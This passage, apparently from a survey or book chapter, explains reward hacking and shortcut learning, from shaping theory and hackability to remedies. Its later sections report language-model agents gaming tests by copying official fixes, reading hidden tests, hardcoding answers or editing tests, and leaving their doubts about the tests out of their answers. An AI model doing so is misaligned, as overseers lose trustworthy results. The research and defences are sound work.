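With discounting, a single loop can still earn shaping reward. If a 20-step loop starts and ends at a state with a potential of −100, and $\gamma=0.99$, each loop earns $(1-0.99^{20})\times100$, or about 18 points, discounted to the moment it starts. But an agent that loops forever collects only 100 points of shaping in total after discounting, the same as an agent that goes to a goal with potential zero. In this sense, no cycle yields a net benefit, as *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) states.

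Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other kind of added reward can make a worse policy the best one in some environment, unless the designer knows more about the environment. Other changes may be harmless in a particular game, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) characterises all the changes that preserve the best policies of a given task.

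### What shaping leaves unrepaired

The theorem guarantees that potential-based shaping preserves the best policy under the original reward, whatever that policy is. In CoastRunners, the game's own points were the original reward, so circling would have remained the best policy. Such shaping would have ruled out the loop only if, as in one version of the story, the designers had added the points themselves.

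It doesn't help with bugs either. In the proof, the rules of the game are whatever the program does, so the blinking platforms in Q\*bert would still have earned just as many points.

The theorem is also about which policy is best, and an agent may never find that policy. Many algorithms store *Q-values*, estimates of the future reward for each action in each state. Wiewiora proved that a learner with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as a learner without shaping whose Q-values start out higher by $\Phi(s)$. The potential acts as a first guess, which experience then corrects. If that guess starts the Q-values below their true level, the time needed to find a goal can grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

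The ideal potential for each state is the best return the agent can still get from it, but a designer who knew those returns would already have solved the task. Klassen's slides describe an estimate for a grid where each attempted move succeeds 80 percent of the time. A square 8 moves from the goal gets a potential of −8/0.8 = −10.

### When a proxy can be hacked

Most proxies don't preserve the ranking of policies, so a designer might settle for less, namely that the true return never falls when the proxy return rises. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (also known as *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*), call a proxy *hackable* relative to a set of policies if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

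$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi')>J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi)\quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi')<J_{\text{true}}(\pi).$$

Suppose a boat has three policies, and the designer cares about the share of the course it completes.

| Policy | Points (proxy) | Course completed (true) |
|---|---|---|
| Finish | 250 | 100% |
| Half the course | 100 | 50% |
| Loop | 1,500 | 10% |

Switching from finishing to looping raises the points but lowers the share of the course completed, so the proxy is hackable. If looping becomes impossible, only the top two rows remain. Both columns rank finishing the course above completing half of it, so the proxy is no longer hackable, even though the scoring hasn't changed. The StarCraft team did something similar when it closed the gap at the edge of the battlefield.

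Small differences in value can determine whether a proxy is hackable. Skalse and colleagues imagine a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen.

| True value of each room | Proxy value | Hackable? |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes: it puts the attic above the other two rooms together |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes: it puts the attic and bedroom above the kitchen |

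A proxy reward could leave out one room without harm, but not two. A proxy that valued unequal rooms equally was harmless as long as the kitchen was worth no more than the other two combined.

### Why chance makes almost every proxy hackable

These safe proxies exist only when the list of possible policies is short. If policies may also choose actions at random, a safe proxy must rank every policy exactly as the true reward does, unless either the proxy or the true reward is constant.

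To see why, we can replace the loop with a boat that stays at the start, earning 0 points and completing 0 percent of the course. The proxy still ranks all three policies correctly. It becomes hackable when we add a fourth policy, in which the boat finishes with a probability of 45 percent and otherwise stays at the start. On average, this policy earns 112.5 points and completes 45 percent of the course, which is 12.5 points more but 5 percentage points less than sailing half the course.

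The same argument works in general. Suppose we mix the best policy and the worst one, choosing the best with probability $\lambda$. For any policy $\pi$, one value of $\lambda$ gives the mixture the same true return as $\pi$, and one gives it the same proxy return. In the example these values are $0.5$ and $0.4$ respectively. If the two values differ, the mixture halfway between them is better than $\pi$ under one reward and worse under the other. To rule this out, the two values must be equal for every policy, and then the two rewards rank all policies the same way.

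Such a boat has to make its random choice once and stick to it. For policies that choose afresh in each state, Skalse and colleagues use the fact that the return is a weighted sum,

$$J(\pi)=\sum_{s,a}R(s,a)\,F_\pi(s,a),$$

where $F_\pi(s,a)$ is the expected discounted number of times that $\pi$ takes action $a$ in state $s$. One can picture each policy as a point with these counts as its coordinates, and each reward as an arrow that ranks the points by how far along it they lie. The policies that involve chance fill a solid region. If two arrows point in different directions, it is always possible to move a little within the region so as to go forwards along one arrow and backwards along the other. Looking only at policies close to the best proxy return doesn't help, and neither does allowing only a trace of randomness, because the remaining policies still fill a region.

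The policies in a finite set are separate points. Turning the reward arrow slightly usually leaves their ranking unchanged, but turning it further eventually makes two policies tie before they swap places. At the tie, the new reward differs from the old one but never reverses its ranking of any two policies. Skalse and colleagues prove that every finite set of policies has such a proxy, provided at least two of them differ in their visit counts. This result covers the set of all deterministic policies in a game with finitely many states and actions.

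Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking" and admit that their definition may be too strict. It treats the random boat, which loses the designer 5 points of progress, the same as the looping boat, which loses 90. It also counts behaviours that do badly on the proxy but very well on the true reward, such as an agent that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes, which designers don't need to guard against. They suggest that later definitions could ignore small losses, or give more weight to policies that training is likely to reach.

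Hackability in this sense doesn't determine whether the true reward will fall in practice. All the proxies Pan and colleagues tested were hackable, unless one happened to rank every policy correctly, but the true reward fell with larger networks in five of the nine cases. The theorem does mean that a designer can't expect a guarantee from the reward function alone, so any guarantee has to come partly from limits on the available policies or on how hard training optimises.

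### Many rules with the same test score

For classifiers, the corresponding idea is *underspecification*. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different rules that do about equally well on held-out data.

They give an example from epidemics. Early case counts determine only the growth rate $\beta-1/D$, where $\beta$ is how many people an infected person infects per day and $D$ is how many days the infection lasts. A disease with $\beta=0.3$ and $D=5$ grows at 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 per day, as does one with $\beta=0.15$ and $D=20$. Nobody can tell them apart from the early data, but in the standard model about 6 percent of the population is infected at the peak of the first epidemic and about 30 percent at the peak of the second.

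D'Amour and colleagues contrast this with what they call structural failures, where the misleading cue improves accuracy on the available data. Surgical ink is one of their examples. If structural failures were the whole problem, networks trained in the same way should fail in the same way.

The researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, changing only the random numbers used in training. They also adapted a larger network, BiT, to ImageNet 30 times. They tested the copies on distorted pictures and on ObjectNet, a collection of pictures of familiar objects in varied settings. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

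| Pictures | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The ResNet copies differed from each other more than 20 times as much on pixelated pictures as on ordinary ones. A copy's ordinary test score was at best a weak guide to how well it did on distorted pictures, so picking the copy with the best score would not have helped much.

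The table also shows a limit of the explanation. Pixelation cost the average ResNet 56 points, and all 50 copies suffered most of that loss. Underspecification, as far as random numbers can reveal it, accounts for the spread of a few points around the average. (Changing only the random numbers explores a small part of the possible rules, so the true range could be much wider.)

Poor handling of pixelation isn't evidence of any particular shortcut, either. D'Amour and colleagues come closer to showing one with 100 versions of the language model BERT, which they trained to judge how similar two sentences are. All the versions matched human ratings about equally well, but chance differences in training made some rely more on a gender stereotype than others. The correlation between a version's gender associations for professions and the real share of women in those jobs ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

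### Easier features first

When several rules fit the training data equally well, chance only partly determines which one a network learns. Networks also tend to favour simple rules, a tendency called *simplicity bias*, which Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) studied in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. They count a feature as simpler when the boundary between the classes needs fewer straight pieces. By this measure, the location rule for stars and moons is as simple as possible. If the shapes are bright on a dark background, a network can add up the brightness in the two star corners, subtract the brightness in the two moon corners and check the sign, which takes one straight boundary. Recognising a shape wherever it appears takes a boundary with many straight pieces.

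In their best-known experiment, each picture had a handwritten digit in the top half and a photograph in the bottom half. In one class, the digit was always 0 and the photograph a car, and in the other, the digit was 1 and the photograph a truck. The researchers trained four standard image networks on 50,000 such pictures, and all of them reached 100 percent accuracy. Shuffling the photographs between pictures did not change the predictions, but shuffling the digits lowered accuracy to chance. The networks had ignored the vehicles completely, although one of the four reached 95.4 percent when trained on the vehicles alone.

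The digits were slightly more reliable than the vehicles here, so it was reasonable to rely on them more, but not to ignore everything else. Another experiment made the simple feature less reliable, using artificial data in which it could give the right answer 95 percent of the time and each of many complex features could give it every time. Small networks trained only on the complex features got everything right. When the simple feature was added, the same kinds of network used only that feature and scored between 94.0 and 94.9 percent on test data.

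The networks' accuracy on the training data was between 98.4 and 99.9 percent. They had presumably memorised most of the cases where the simple feature gave the wrong answer, which left little error to push them towards the complex features.

A small calculation suggests how training ends up with the simple feature. Let the label $y$ be 1 or −1. The simple feature $x_1$ equals the label. The complex feature $x_2$ is 0 when the label is 1, and is either 1 or −1, equally often, when the label is −1. Both determine the label perfectly. Early in training, a feature's weight moves roughly in proportion to the average of $y$ times the feature:

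$$\text{average of }y\,x_1=1,\qquad \text{average of }y\,x_2=0.$$

Every example pushes the weight on $x_1$ in the same direction, while the pushes on the weight for $x_2$ cancel out. By the time a network could begin to combine its units into a rule for $x_2$, the rule based on $x_1$ already classifies every example correctly. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues prove a version of this for a network with one hidden layer. With $d$ input features, the weights on the simple feature end up larger than those on the complex one by a factor of roughly $\sqrt d$.

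Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) criticize earlier studies of simplicity bias for relying on partly artificial data, which they did because nobody had a general definition of a feature. Their paper, *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, rigorously defines the bias for networks with one hidden layer. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reviews evidence that networks learn simple functions before complex ones, and smooth patterns before rapidly varying ones. It adds that the bias can harm performance on one group of examples just because that group is harder for the model to learn, even when the data is balanced and has no obvious shortcut.

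Shah, Tamuly and colleagues hypothesize that classifiers rely on cues such as rulers or hospital markers because those cues are simple, but none of this proves it. The hypothesis is plausible for a copyright tag that always sits in the same corner. It is harder to check for whatever identifies a hospital from almost any patch of an X-ray, because no one has counted the straight pieces a decision boundary would need to use that cue.

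### Hacks and shortcuts side by side

Set next to each other, the two halves of the theory have the same structure.

| | Agent trained on a reward | Classifier trained on labels |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy | Points | Agreement with the labels |
| Where it matches the task | Behaviours the designer had in mind | Pictures from the same source |
| What the search favours | Whatever earns more | Whatever lowers the loss soonest |
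| Usual check | The reward curve | Held-out pictures from that source |

For both game-playing agents and image classifiers, a proxy is good or bad only relative to a set of cases. Points were a good measure of racing among boats that raced, and location identified stars perfectly in pictures with the usual placement. Training then produces a system that scores well on the proxy, and the usual check can't detect whether it has learned the intended task, because the check uses the same points or the same kind of picture.

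The definition of hackability does not cover the typical shortcut. The location rule and the shape rule score equally on the training pictures, so the training score is unhackable relative to those two rules, yet the network still learned the wrong one. Hackability concerns cases where the proxy scores the wrong behaviour higher, so explaining what a network learns when the scores are tied requires underspecification and simplicity bias instead.

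### Agents make their own new cases

The comparison stops holding as training proceeds, because an agent's behaviour determines what it trains on. An exploit that starts out rare can become most of its experience. Suppose the boat loops in 1 episode out of 1,000 and finishes in the rest, and each round of training multiplies the odds of looping by the ratio of the two rewards. With 1,500 points for looping and 250 for finishing, that ratio is 6. The share of looping episodes then goes from 0.1 percent to 0.6, 3.5, 18, 56 and 89 percent in five rounds. Real algorithms don't follow this rule exactly, but they have the same feedback between behaviour and training data.

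If one kind of picture makes up a thousandth of a classifier's training set, it still makes up a thousandth on the hundredth pass. The network may come to rely more heavily on a shortcut, but that doesn't add pictures where the shortcut works. This is one reason a few counterexamples can have such a large effect in supervised learning.

During training, an agent also keeps moving away from the behaviours on which its reward was checked. A proxy that ranked the early policies correctly may therefore rank later ones badly. Gao and colleagues explain most of the fall in true reward under heavy optimisation this way. Imitation learning falls between the agent and classifier cases. The recordings are fixed, as they are for a classifier, but once the network drives, its actions affect what it sees, so when it fails to brake, the brake light stays off.

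### The compression account

Wang and colleagues have proposed a single explanation for reward hacking in large models, the *Proxy Compression Hypothesis*. Let $z$ stand for everything people care about in an answer $y$ to a request $x$, such as truthfulness, tone and safety. The evaluator reduces all this to one score,

$$e(x,y)=C(z;x,y),$$

where $C$ is a "compression operator" that gives different behaviours the same score. A valid proof and a fabricated one may earn equal marks, for instance. Strong optimisation then pushes the model towards whichever is cheaper to produce. Finally, the model and its evaluator adapt to each other, which Wang and colleagues say often stabilises the evaluator's blind spots instead of removing them.

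This framework fits much of what the theorems describe. Behaviours with equal scores are ties, and a preference for the easier one resembles simplicity bias. The framework can sort cases, but it can't by itself predict when a hack will appear or how bad it will be, because its formula specifies only that the score depends on $z$, not how much gets lost. By contrast, Gao and colleagues' formula gave a curve that further data could have contradicted.

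Hacking depends on whether the proxy and the true reward rank behaviours differently. Compression also seems not to be the cause, since the true reward compresses $z$ into a single number too. The cleaning robot's proxy of 1, 1, 0 ignores the kitchen and is still unhackable, as long as the robot doesn't choose by chance. One of Pan's traffic proxies left nothing out and only penalised lane changes too lightly, yet larger networks did worse on the true reward.

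The evidence on mutual adaptation is mixed. When Ibarz and colleagues kept updating their reward models, exploits in Atari games disappeared, and hacks lasted only when the models were frozen. The evaluators in that experiment could see what was wrong in the new clips. Evaluators who watched the robot hand through a single camera couldn't see the fault, and more of their judgements would probably have reinforced it. Wang and colleagues' claim may hold only for faults that the evaluator can't see.

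They also describe reward hacking as "the inevitable consequence of optimization under information bottlenecks", but the mathematics doesn't show that it is inevitable, since a proxy can be hackable without being hacked.

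## Tested ways to make rewards and training data more reliable

A hackable reward does no harm if the agent never learns to exploit it. Researchers have tested several ways to keep agents from learning such behaviour, and others to stop classifiers from relying on the wrong cue. Nearly all of these methods need something in advance that a designer may not have, such as a trusted policy or labels showing which images contain a misleading cue like a ruler.

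### Treating the written reward as evidence

Designers write a reward with particular situations in mind. In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues built an agent that treats the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants, interpreting it in light of those situations.

In one example, Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She never thinks of lava, and her training map has none. A reward that penalises lava, one that ignores it and one that favours it would all produce the same route on that map. Her choice of reward therefore gives no evidence of how she feels about lava.

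The reward for a route $\xi$ is a weighted sum $w\cdot\phi(\xi)$ of features, such as the number of grass squares it crosses. If $w^*$ stands for the weights Alice really wants and $\tilde w$ for the ones she wrote, the method assumes

$$P(\tilde w\mid w^*)\propto\exp\!\big(\beta\,\mathbb E[\,w^*\!\cdot\phi(\xi)\,]\big).$$

The expectation is over the routes the robot would take on the training map under $\tilde w$, and $\beta$ represents how good Alice is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible $w^*$.

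The robot samples some plausible reward functions and chooses the plan with the best worst-case score across them. Suppose each step costs 1 point, a short route takes 5 steps and crosses one square of lava, and a detour takes 9 steps and avoids the lava. If lava could plausibly be worth −10, 0 or +10, the short route earns −15, −5 or +5, while the detour always earns −9. The robot takes the detour because its worst score, −9, is better than the short route's worst score, −15.

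In simulations with lava on 5 percent of the test map, the robot that inferred plausible rewards drove into lava less often than one that took the written reward literally, even when it had no "lava" feature and had to use 50 raw measurements of each square. Both robots did worse when the reward depended on a classifier that could label terrain only as grass, dirt or target. The literal robot did worse because the classifier could mistake lava for the target. The other robot did worse because it had to infer plausible rewards from the classifier's output, which made the inference harder.

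The method needs a model of the training environment and a set of candidate rewards that includes something close to the right one. It also has to solve many planning problems, which is slow in any environment larger than a small grid. A robot that plans for the worst also avoids unexpected things that would be good, such as a pot of gold.

Inverse reward design would probably not have helped with the boat race. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their test to a racing game in which earning points goes together with winning when the designer writes the reward, but not later. In CoastRunners, the points already favoured circling in the game the designers had in mind. An agent that assumes the written reward produces good behaviour in that game would infer that the designers wanted it to circle. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) makes the same assumption.

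A single reward that works in every training environment is also hard to write. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) lets the designer write a separate reward for each environment, then combines them, treating each as separate evidence. The paper reports that this took designers less work and gave better results overall.

### Staying close to a trusted policy

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start from a policy that people already find acceptable, such as ordinary human driving. They ask how closely the proxy reward $\tilde R$ follows the true reward $R$ in the situations that this policy meets:

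$$r=\mathbb E_{\mu_0}\!\left[\frac{\tilde R(s,a)-J_0(\tilde R)}{\tilde\sigma}\cdot\frac{R(s,a)-J_0(R)}{\sigma}\right].$$

Here $\mu_0(s,a)$ is the share of time that the trusted policy spends in state $s$ taking action $a$, with later steps discounted. $J_0$ is the average of each reward under that policy, and $\tilde\sigma$ and $\sigma$ are the rewards' standard deviations. A reward counts as a proxy if $r$ is above zero. Hacking occurs when a policy trained on the proxy earns less true reward than the trusted policy.

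The relationship between average speed and commute time depends on which policy is driving. Higher average speed goes with shorter commutes among human drivers, but it went with longer commutes among the agents that Pan and colleagues trained on average speed. Those agents had learned to stop a car on the ramp, which human drivers almost never do.

To keep an agent out of such situations, Laidlaw and colleagues train it to maximise

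$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi)-\lambda\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_0)},\qquad \chi^2=\mathbb E_{\mu_\pi}\!\left[\frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)}{\mu_0(s,a)}-1\right].$$

The penalty grows when the agent spends time where the trusted policy seldom goes. They also prove a guarantee. Measured in standard deviations under the trusted policy, the gain in true reward is at least

$$\frac1r\left(\text{gain in proxy reward}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

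With $r=0.8$, $\chi^2=1$ and a proxy gain of 0.9, the square root is 0.6, so the true reward must rise by at least (0.9 − 0.6)/0.8, or about 0.38. With $r=0.3$ and the other values unchanged, the square root is 0.95, so the bound is negative and the true reward might drop.

Developers of language models usually penalise changes in the choice of action instead, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, but small changes can add up over many steps. If a trusted policy steps left or right with equal probability and a new policy steps right 55 percent of the time, the divergence at each step is only about 0.005. After 1,000 steps, the new policy is on average 100 places to the right of the start, while the trusted policy is usually within about 32 places of it. Similarly, in the blood glucose simulation, an agent that gave slightly less insulin each time left the patient far outside the healthy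 range.

The $\chi^2$ measure is also more sensitive than the Kullback–Leibler divergence to states that the trusted policy rarely visits. If an agent spends a tenth of its steps in a state where the trusted policy spends one step in 10,000, that state adds about 100 to $\chi^2$ and 0.7 to the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the trusted policy spends only one step in a million there, the state adds about 10,000 to $\chi^2$ and 1.2 to the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

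The researchers tested the idea on Pan's simulations and on the game where a robot waters tomatoes. In the glucose task, they used health as the true reward and a proxy that rewarded low insulin costs, which avoids the doubt about whether Pan's larger network had really done worse. The table gives the median true reward from five runs (higher is better).

| Task | No penalty | Trusted policy | Penalty on actions | Penalty on states and actions visited | Trained on true reward |
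|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −57.4 | −2.28 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| COVID-19 | −29.6 | −12.26 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Blood glucose (thousands) | −599 | −72.6 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 2.35 | 5.86 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

The action column uses the usual Kullback–Leibler penalty, and the next column uses $\chi^2$. Both penalties prevented the collapse that occurred without a penalty. The penalty on visited states and actions closed about 85 percent of the gap between the trusted policy and training on the true reward in the traffic and glucose tasks, but only 11 percent in the COVID-19 task. A variant based on states alone did worse than the action penalty on traffic, so the advantage over the action penalty depends on the version.

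For a chatbot that writes one answer and stops, penalising actions and penalising visited states are equivalent. In this setting, training with a $\chi^2$ penalty gave a true reward of 16.94 and training with the usual measure gave 16.81, compared with 16.37 for the starting model and 9.16 for training without a penalty.

These results use the best penalty strength, which the researchers chose by looking at the true reward. A designer without that reward would have to guess. The strength recommended in theory is $\lambda=\tilde\sigma\sqrt{1-r^2}$, but computing $r$ also takes some measurements of the true reward. However, Laidlaw and colleagues found that $\chi^2$ worked over a wider range of strengths.

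A poor trusted policy limits what the agent can learn. The guarantee is only relative to that policy, so an agent can satisfy it and still be bad at the task. It also can't cover improvements that lie in states the trusted policy never visits. A boat held close to the policy of a beginner who never reached the second half of the course would have little chance of finishing. If the trusted policy already circled in the lagoon, the penalty would help keep the boat there.

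### Training for the worst-off group

Image classifiers offer a different opportunity, because the designer can change which mistakes count. Ordinary training lowers the average loss. *Worst-group training* sorts the pictures into groups and lowers the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_g\ L_g(\theta).$$

The Waterbirds benchmark, which pastes birds onto land or water backgrounds, has four groups, one for each pairing of bird type and background. Most waterbirds appear on water and most landbirds on land, so a network can do well on average by relying on the background. Sagawa and colleagues used the benchmark in 2020 to test worst-group training.

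A network can have a slightly higher average accuracy than another and still fail on most birds in unfamiliar places. In an invented example, 950 of 1,000 test pictures have the usual background and 50 have an unusual one. A network that gets 99 percent of the usual pictures and 40 percent of the unusual ones right has an average accuracy of 96.1 percent. Another that gets 96 percent of the usual pictures and 85 percent of the unusual ones right averages 95.5 percent.

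A large network can meet this objective just by memorising the few unusual training pictures. Every group's training loss is then close to zero, so training has nothing left to correct in the worst group. Sagawa and colleagues therefore combined the method with measures that limit memorising, such as stopping training early. The method also requires knowing each training picture's group, so someone must label the background as well as the bird.

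### Unlearning rulers and ink

A designer who has labelled which images contain a misleading cue can also train a network to discard that cue. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei (2021), in *Skin Deep Unlearning*, attached a second classifier to a skin-cancer network. The second classifier predicts from the network's internal features whether an image contains a ruler. Training improves the second classifier while changing the skin-cancer network's features to make those predictions fail. If a well-trained second classifier still fails, the features probably contain little information about rulers.

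The researchers deliberately strengthened the link between ink and malignancy in the training data by removing pictures of inked benign lesions and adding many altered copies of inked malignant ones. They prepared a second collection in a similar way for rulers. They tested the networks on the 130 lesions from the ink study by Winkler and colleagues, adding rulers by computer. The table gives the average AUC over six runs for three versions of the method.

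| Training | Plain (ink test) | With ink | Plain (ruler test) | With ruler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.990 | 0.902 | 0.999 | 0.831 |
| Learning Not to Learn | 0.991 | 0.957 | 0.997 | 0.874 |
| Turning a Blind Eye | 0.998 | 0.917 | 0.992 | 0.938 |
| Combination of the two | 0.998 | 0.949 | 0.999 | 0.958 |

The best version of unlearning for rulers recovered about three-quarters of the AUC lost to them, and the best version for ink recovered over 60 percent of the AUC lost to it, with no loss of performance on plain pictures. But the best version for ink was the worst for rulers, so a designer would have to try several. AUC is also a weak measure here, because in the original ink study it fell only a little while false alarms more than tripled. A higher AUC therefore doesn't show how many false alarms unlearning prevents.

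The researchers labelled rulers by hand in a collection of 35,574 pictures. They detected ink by its colour and checked the results by hand, and they used picture size as a proxy for camera type. Unlearning camera type with the Turning a Blind Eye method raised one network's AUC on Korean photographs from 0.768 to 0.857 but lowered another's from 0.704 to 0.617.

Bissoto, Valle and Avila tried a similar approach in 2020, with seven extra classifiers, one for each of seven kinds of artefact, and concluded that it was not ready for the problem. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei object that nobody tested the seven separately, so they may have interfered with one another, and add that the earlier networks improved on pictures very unlike the training data. Their own success came from a collection they had skewed on purpose, with one known cue to remove. An ordinary collection has many weaker cues,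 so the 2020 result is a better guide to what designers should expect.

### Cutting the lesion out

Keeping only the lesion from each picture removes all the artefacts around it, including ones nobody has noticed. *Reducing the Impact of Confounding Factors on Skin Cancer Classification* (2021) compares networks trained on whole pictures with networks trained on lesions that another network had cut out. The researchers used two training collections, HAM and ISIC, and HAM has far fewer artefacts. The table gives balanced accuracy, averaged over five runs.

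| Training collection | Test pictures | Whole picture | Lesion cut out |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAM | Same source | 89.4% | 87.6% |
| HAM | Other sources | 57.6% | 69.9% |
| HAM | All | 66.7% | 75.6% |
| ISIC | Same source | 80.0% | 77.1% |
| ISIC | Other sources | 77.6% | 78.2% |
| ISIC | All | 78.3% | 77.4% |

Using only the cut-out lesion lowered accuracy on the familiar source and raised it elsewhere, as one would expect from removing a shortcut. But the outside gain was tiny for ISIC, and for HAM it came mostly from one Portuguese hospital whose pictures have black corners. Cropping just those corners raised the HAM network's balanced accuracy there from 63.2 to 79.6 percent, while using the cut-out lesions raised it to 84.4 percent. For both training collections, the cut-out lesions gave worse results on pictures from two German hospitals.

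Poor outlines may explain the German results. But when the researchers used outlines that a dermatologist had drawn for the Portuguese pictures, the ISIC network's balanced accuracy fell from 86.4 to 76.1 percent. The network may have adapted to the other network's outlines, which would make the outline a new cue. Cutting out the lesion also leaves any ink or hair on it and removes real evidence in the surrounding skin.

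These methods differ most in what someone has to label.

| Remedy | What the designer must supply |
|---|---|
| Worst-group training | The group of every training picture |
| Unlearning | A label for the artefact in every training picture |
| Painting over patches, as Nauta and colleagues did | A way to find the patches |
| Cutting out the lesion | Outlines of lesions, but no labels for artefacts |

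### Closing loopholes in test environments

With language-model agents, designers can often repair the environment without retraining the model. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) followed three such repairs in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*. They checked each by replaying the old exploit and then letting agents make new attempts at the task.

In one programming task, an agent copied the official fix from the project's stored history. Removing that part of the history made the agent's recorded copying command fail, and new attempts solved the task legitimately. The answer's location also appeared in a settings field, but the test software never used that field, so deleting it alone would have seemed to fix the problem without changing anything.

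In another task, agents had to reconstruct a description of an industrial robot. Three models had downloaded an existing description, each from a different place, so the researchers blocked all network access instead of individual addresses. They then gave each model three more attempts. No model reached the file in these nine attempts, but only one attempt passed.

A repair to another programming task blocked the recorded command but left a readable copy of the hidden test elsewhere. Replaying the command failed, as intended, but one of seven new attempts reached the test through the copy. After the researchers deleted the copy, no attempt in the next round reached the test, and one passed legitimately. Three tasks are too few to show how often repairs fail in this way, but they show that a failed replay isn't enough to confirm that a repair works.

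Another approach is to have a model attack a task's checks before ordinary agents encounter them. Luo and colleagues cite a *hacker–fixer loop* by Zhong, Segal and colleagues, in which one model looks for exploits, another changes the checks to reject them, and a third confirms that legitimate solutions still pass. On KernelBench, a set of programming tasks, the attacker's success rate fell from 62 percent to 0, though a stronger attacker than those in the experiment might still succeed.

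### Checks the agent cannot see

An agent can't easily tailor its work to a test it has never read. METR reported in 2025 that o3, an OpenAI model, reward-hacked in 30.4 percent of its runs on one set of tasks and 0.7 percent on another. Luo and colleagues repeat the suggestion that the rates may differ partly because agents could see the scoring function in the first set. The tasks also differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't measure the effect of hiding a test.

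Hidden checks are more clearly useful for detection. In the BAITBENCH experiments, the gap between public and held-out scores exposed agents that had relied on a planted shortcut. But a hidden check can leak, as the forgotten copy did, or be wrong. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (Gomez, 2026) used programming problems with faulty tests. In at least one problem, the known fault was only in the hidden tests. A correct program could fail them, so Gomez built independent checkers to decide which solutions were right.

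### A way to report a broken task

An agent may have no honest way to pass a faulty test. Gomez gave eight models a tool for reporting the fault, a written policy against hacking, or both. Hacking meant writing expected answers into the program or editing the tests. Each row covers 360 runs on nine problems.

| What the agent had | Runs with hacking |
|---|---|
| Neither | 23.6% |
| A brief instruction not to hack | 16.9% |
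| Reporting tool | 15.0% |
| Written policy | 9.7% |
| Reporting tool and policy | 5.3% |

With both the tool and the policy, six of the eight models stopped hacking completely. Models solved 52.5 percent of problems with both, compared with 50.6 percent with neither, and cost did not detectably change. The policy alone raised costs by about 14 percent. One model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, hacked more often when it had only the tool or only the policy, and improved only with both.

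The remedy worked better against prewritten answers, which fell from 50 runs to 4, than against edited tests, which fell from 35 runs to 15. Gomez counts editing a test as hacking even if the agent also submitted a correct program, as some did.

Agents often expressed concern about the tests in their reasoning or code comments but didn't mention it in their answer. They used the reporting tool in 16.4 percent of runs when they had only the tool and in 26.4 percent when they also had the policy. Of the 154 reports, 153 identified the real fault, so the tool also helped find broken tests.

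The tool came with advice that reporting is always better than gaming the tests, so its effect is hard to separate from that of the advice. The evidence is also limited to nine problems from one benchmark. The method doesn't require a list of faults in advance, but someone has to read the reports and fix the tests.

### A procedure for designers

None of these remedies is safe to use without checking the result. Together, the experiments support the following routine.

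1. Keep a measure of the real task and never train on it. In the skin study, pictures from the familiar source favoured the whole-picture networks, while those from other hospitals favoured the cut-out lesions. Check the measure itself as well, since Gomez found faults in hidden tests.

2. Watch what the system does, including in its best runs. Language models can help. In *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026), the best ones sorted transcripts into hacking and honest work with over 93 percent accuracy. On long tasks with tools, however, the four strongest detectors tested on every source were 10.7 to 15.9 points less accurate than on the rest, so people should read some of those transcripts themselves.

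3. Look for loops and for states outside the normal range. If an agent can repeat a series of actions for profit, work out what an endless loop would earn. Compare the states it visits with those of a trusted policy, because the glucose agent's individual choices looked almost normal. Pan's detectors, which compared only choices of action, came close to chance on some tasks.

4. Change things that should not matter. Adding rulers to the same lesions lowered an ordinary network's AUC from 0.999 to 0.831. Cropping black corners raised another network's specificity from 30.9 to 65.8 percent. A large change is a reason to investigate, though the edit itself may also have disturbed the network.

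5. After every patch, replay the old exploit, run new attempts and confirm that an honest solution still passes. Replay alone would have missed the second copy of the hidden test.

### Is patching endless?

This routine may never finish, because each repair covers one fault and the next agent may find another. Luo and colleagues found some evidence of this when they compared GPT-5.1 with the later GPT-5.6 Sol on programming tasks that both had passed. GPT-5.6 Sol hacked 70 tasks that GPT-5.1 had passed without hacking, and the reverse happened on one task. A task that seemed sound with GPT-5.1 might therefore need repair for a later model. Hacking then fell to zero in GPT-6 Astra, but the test settings were not the same for every model, so the change of model may not explain the drop.

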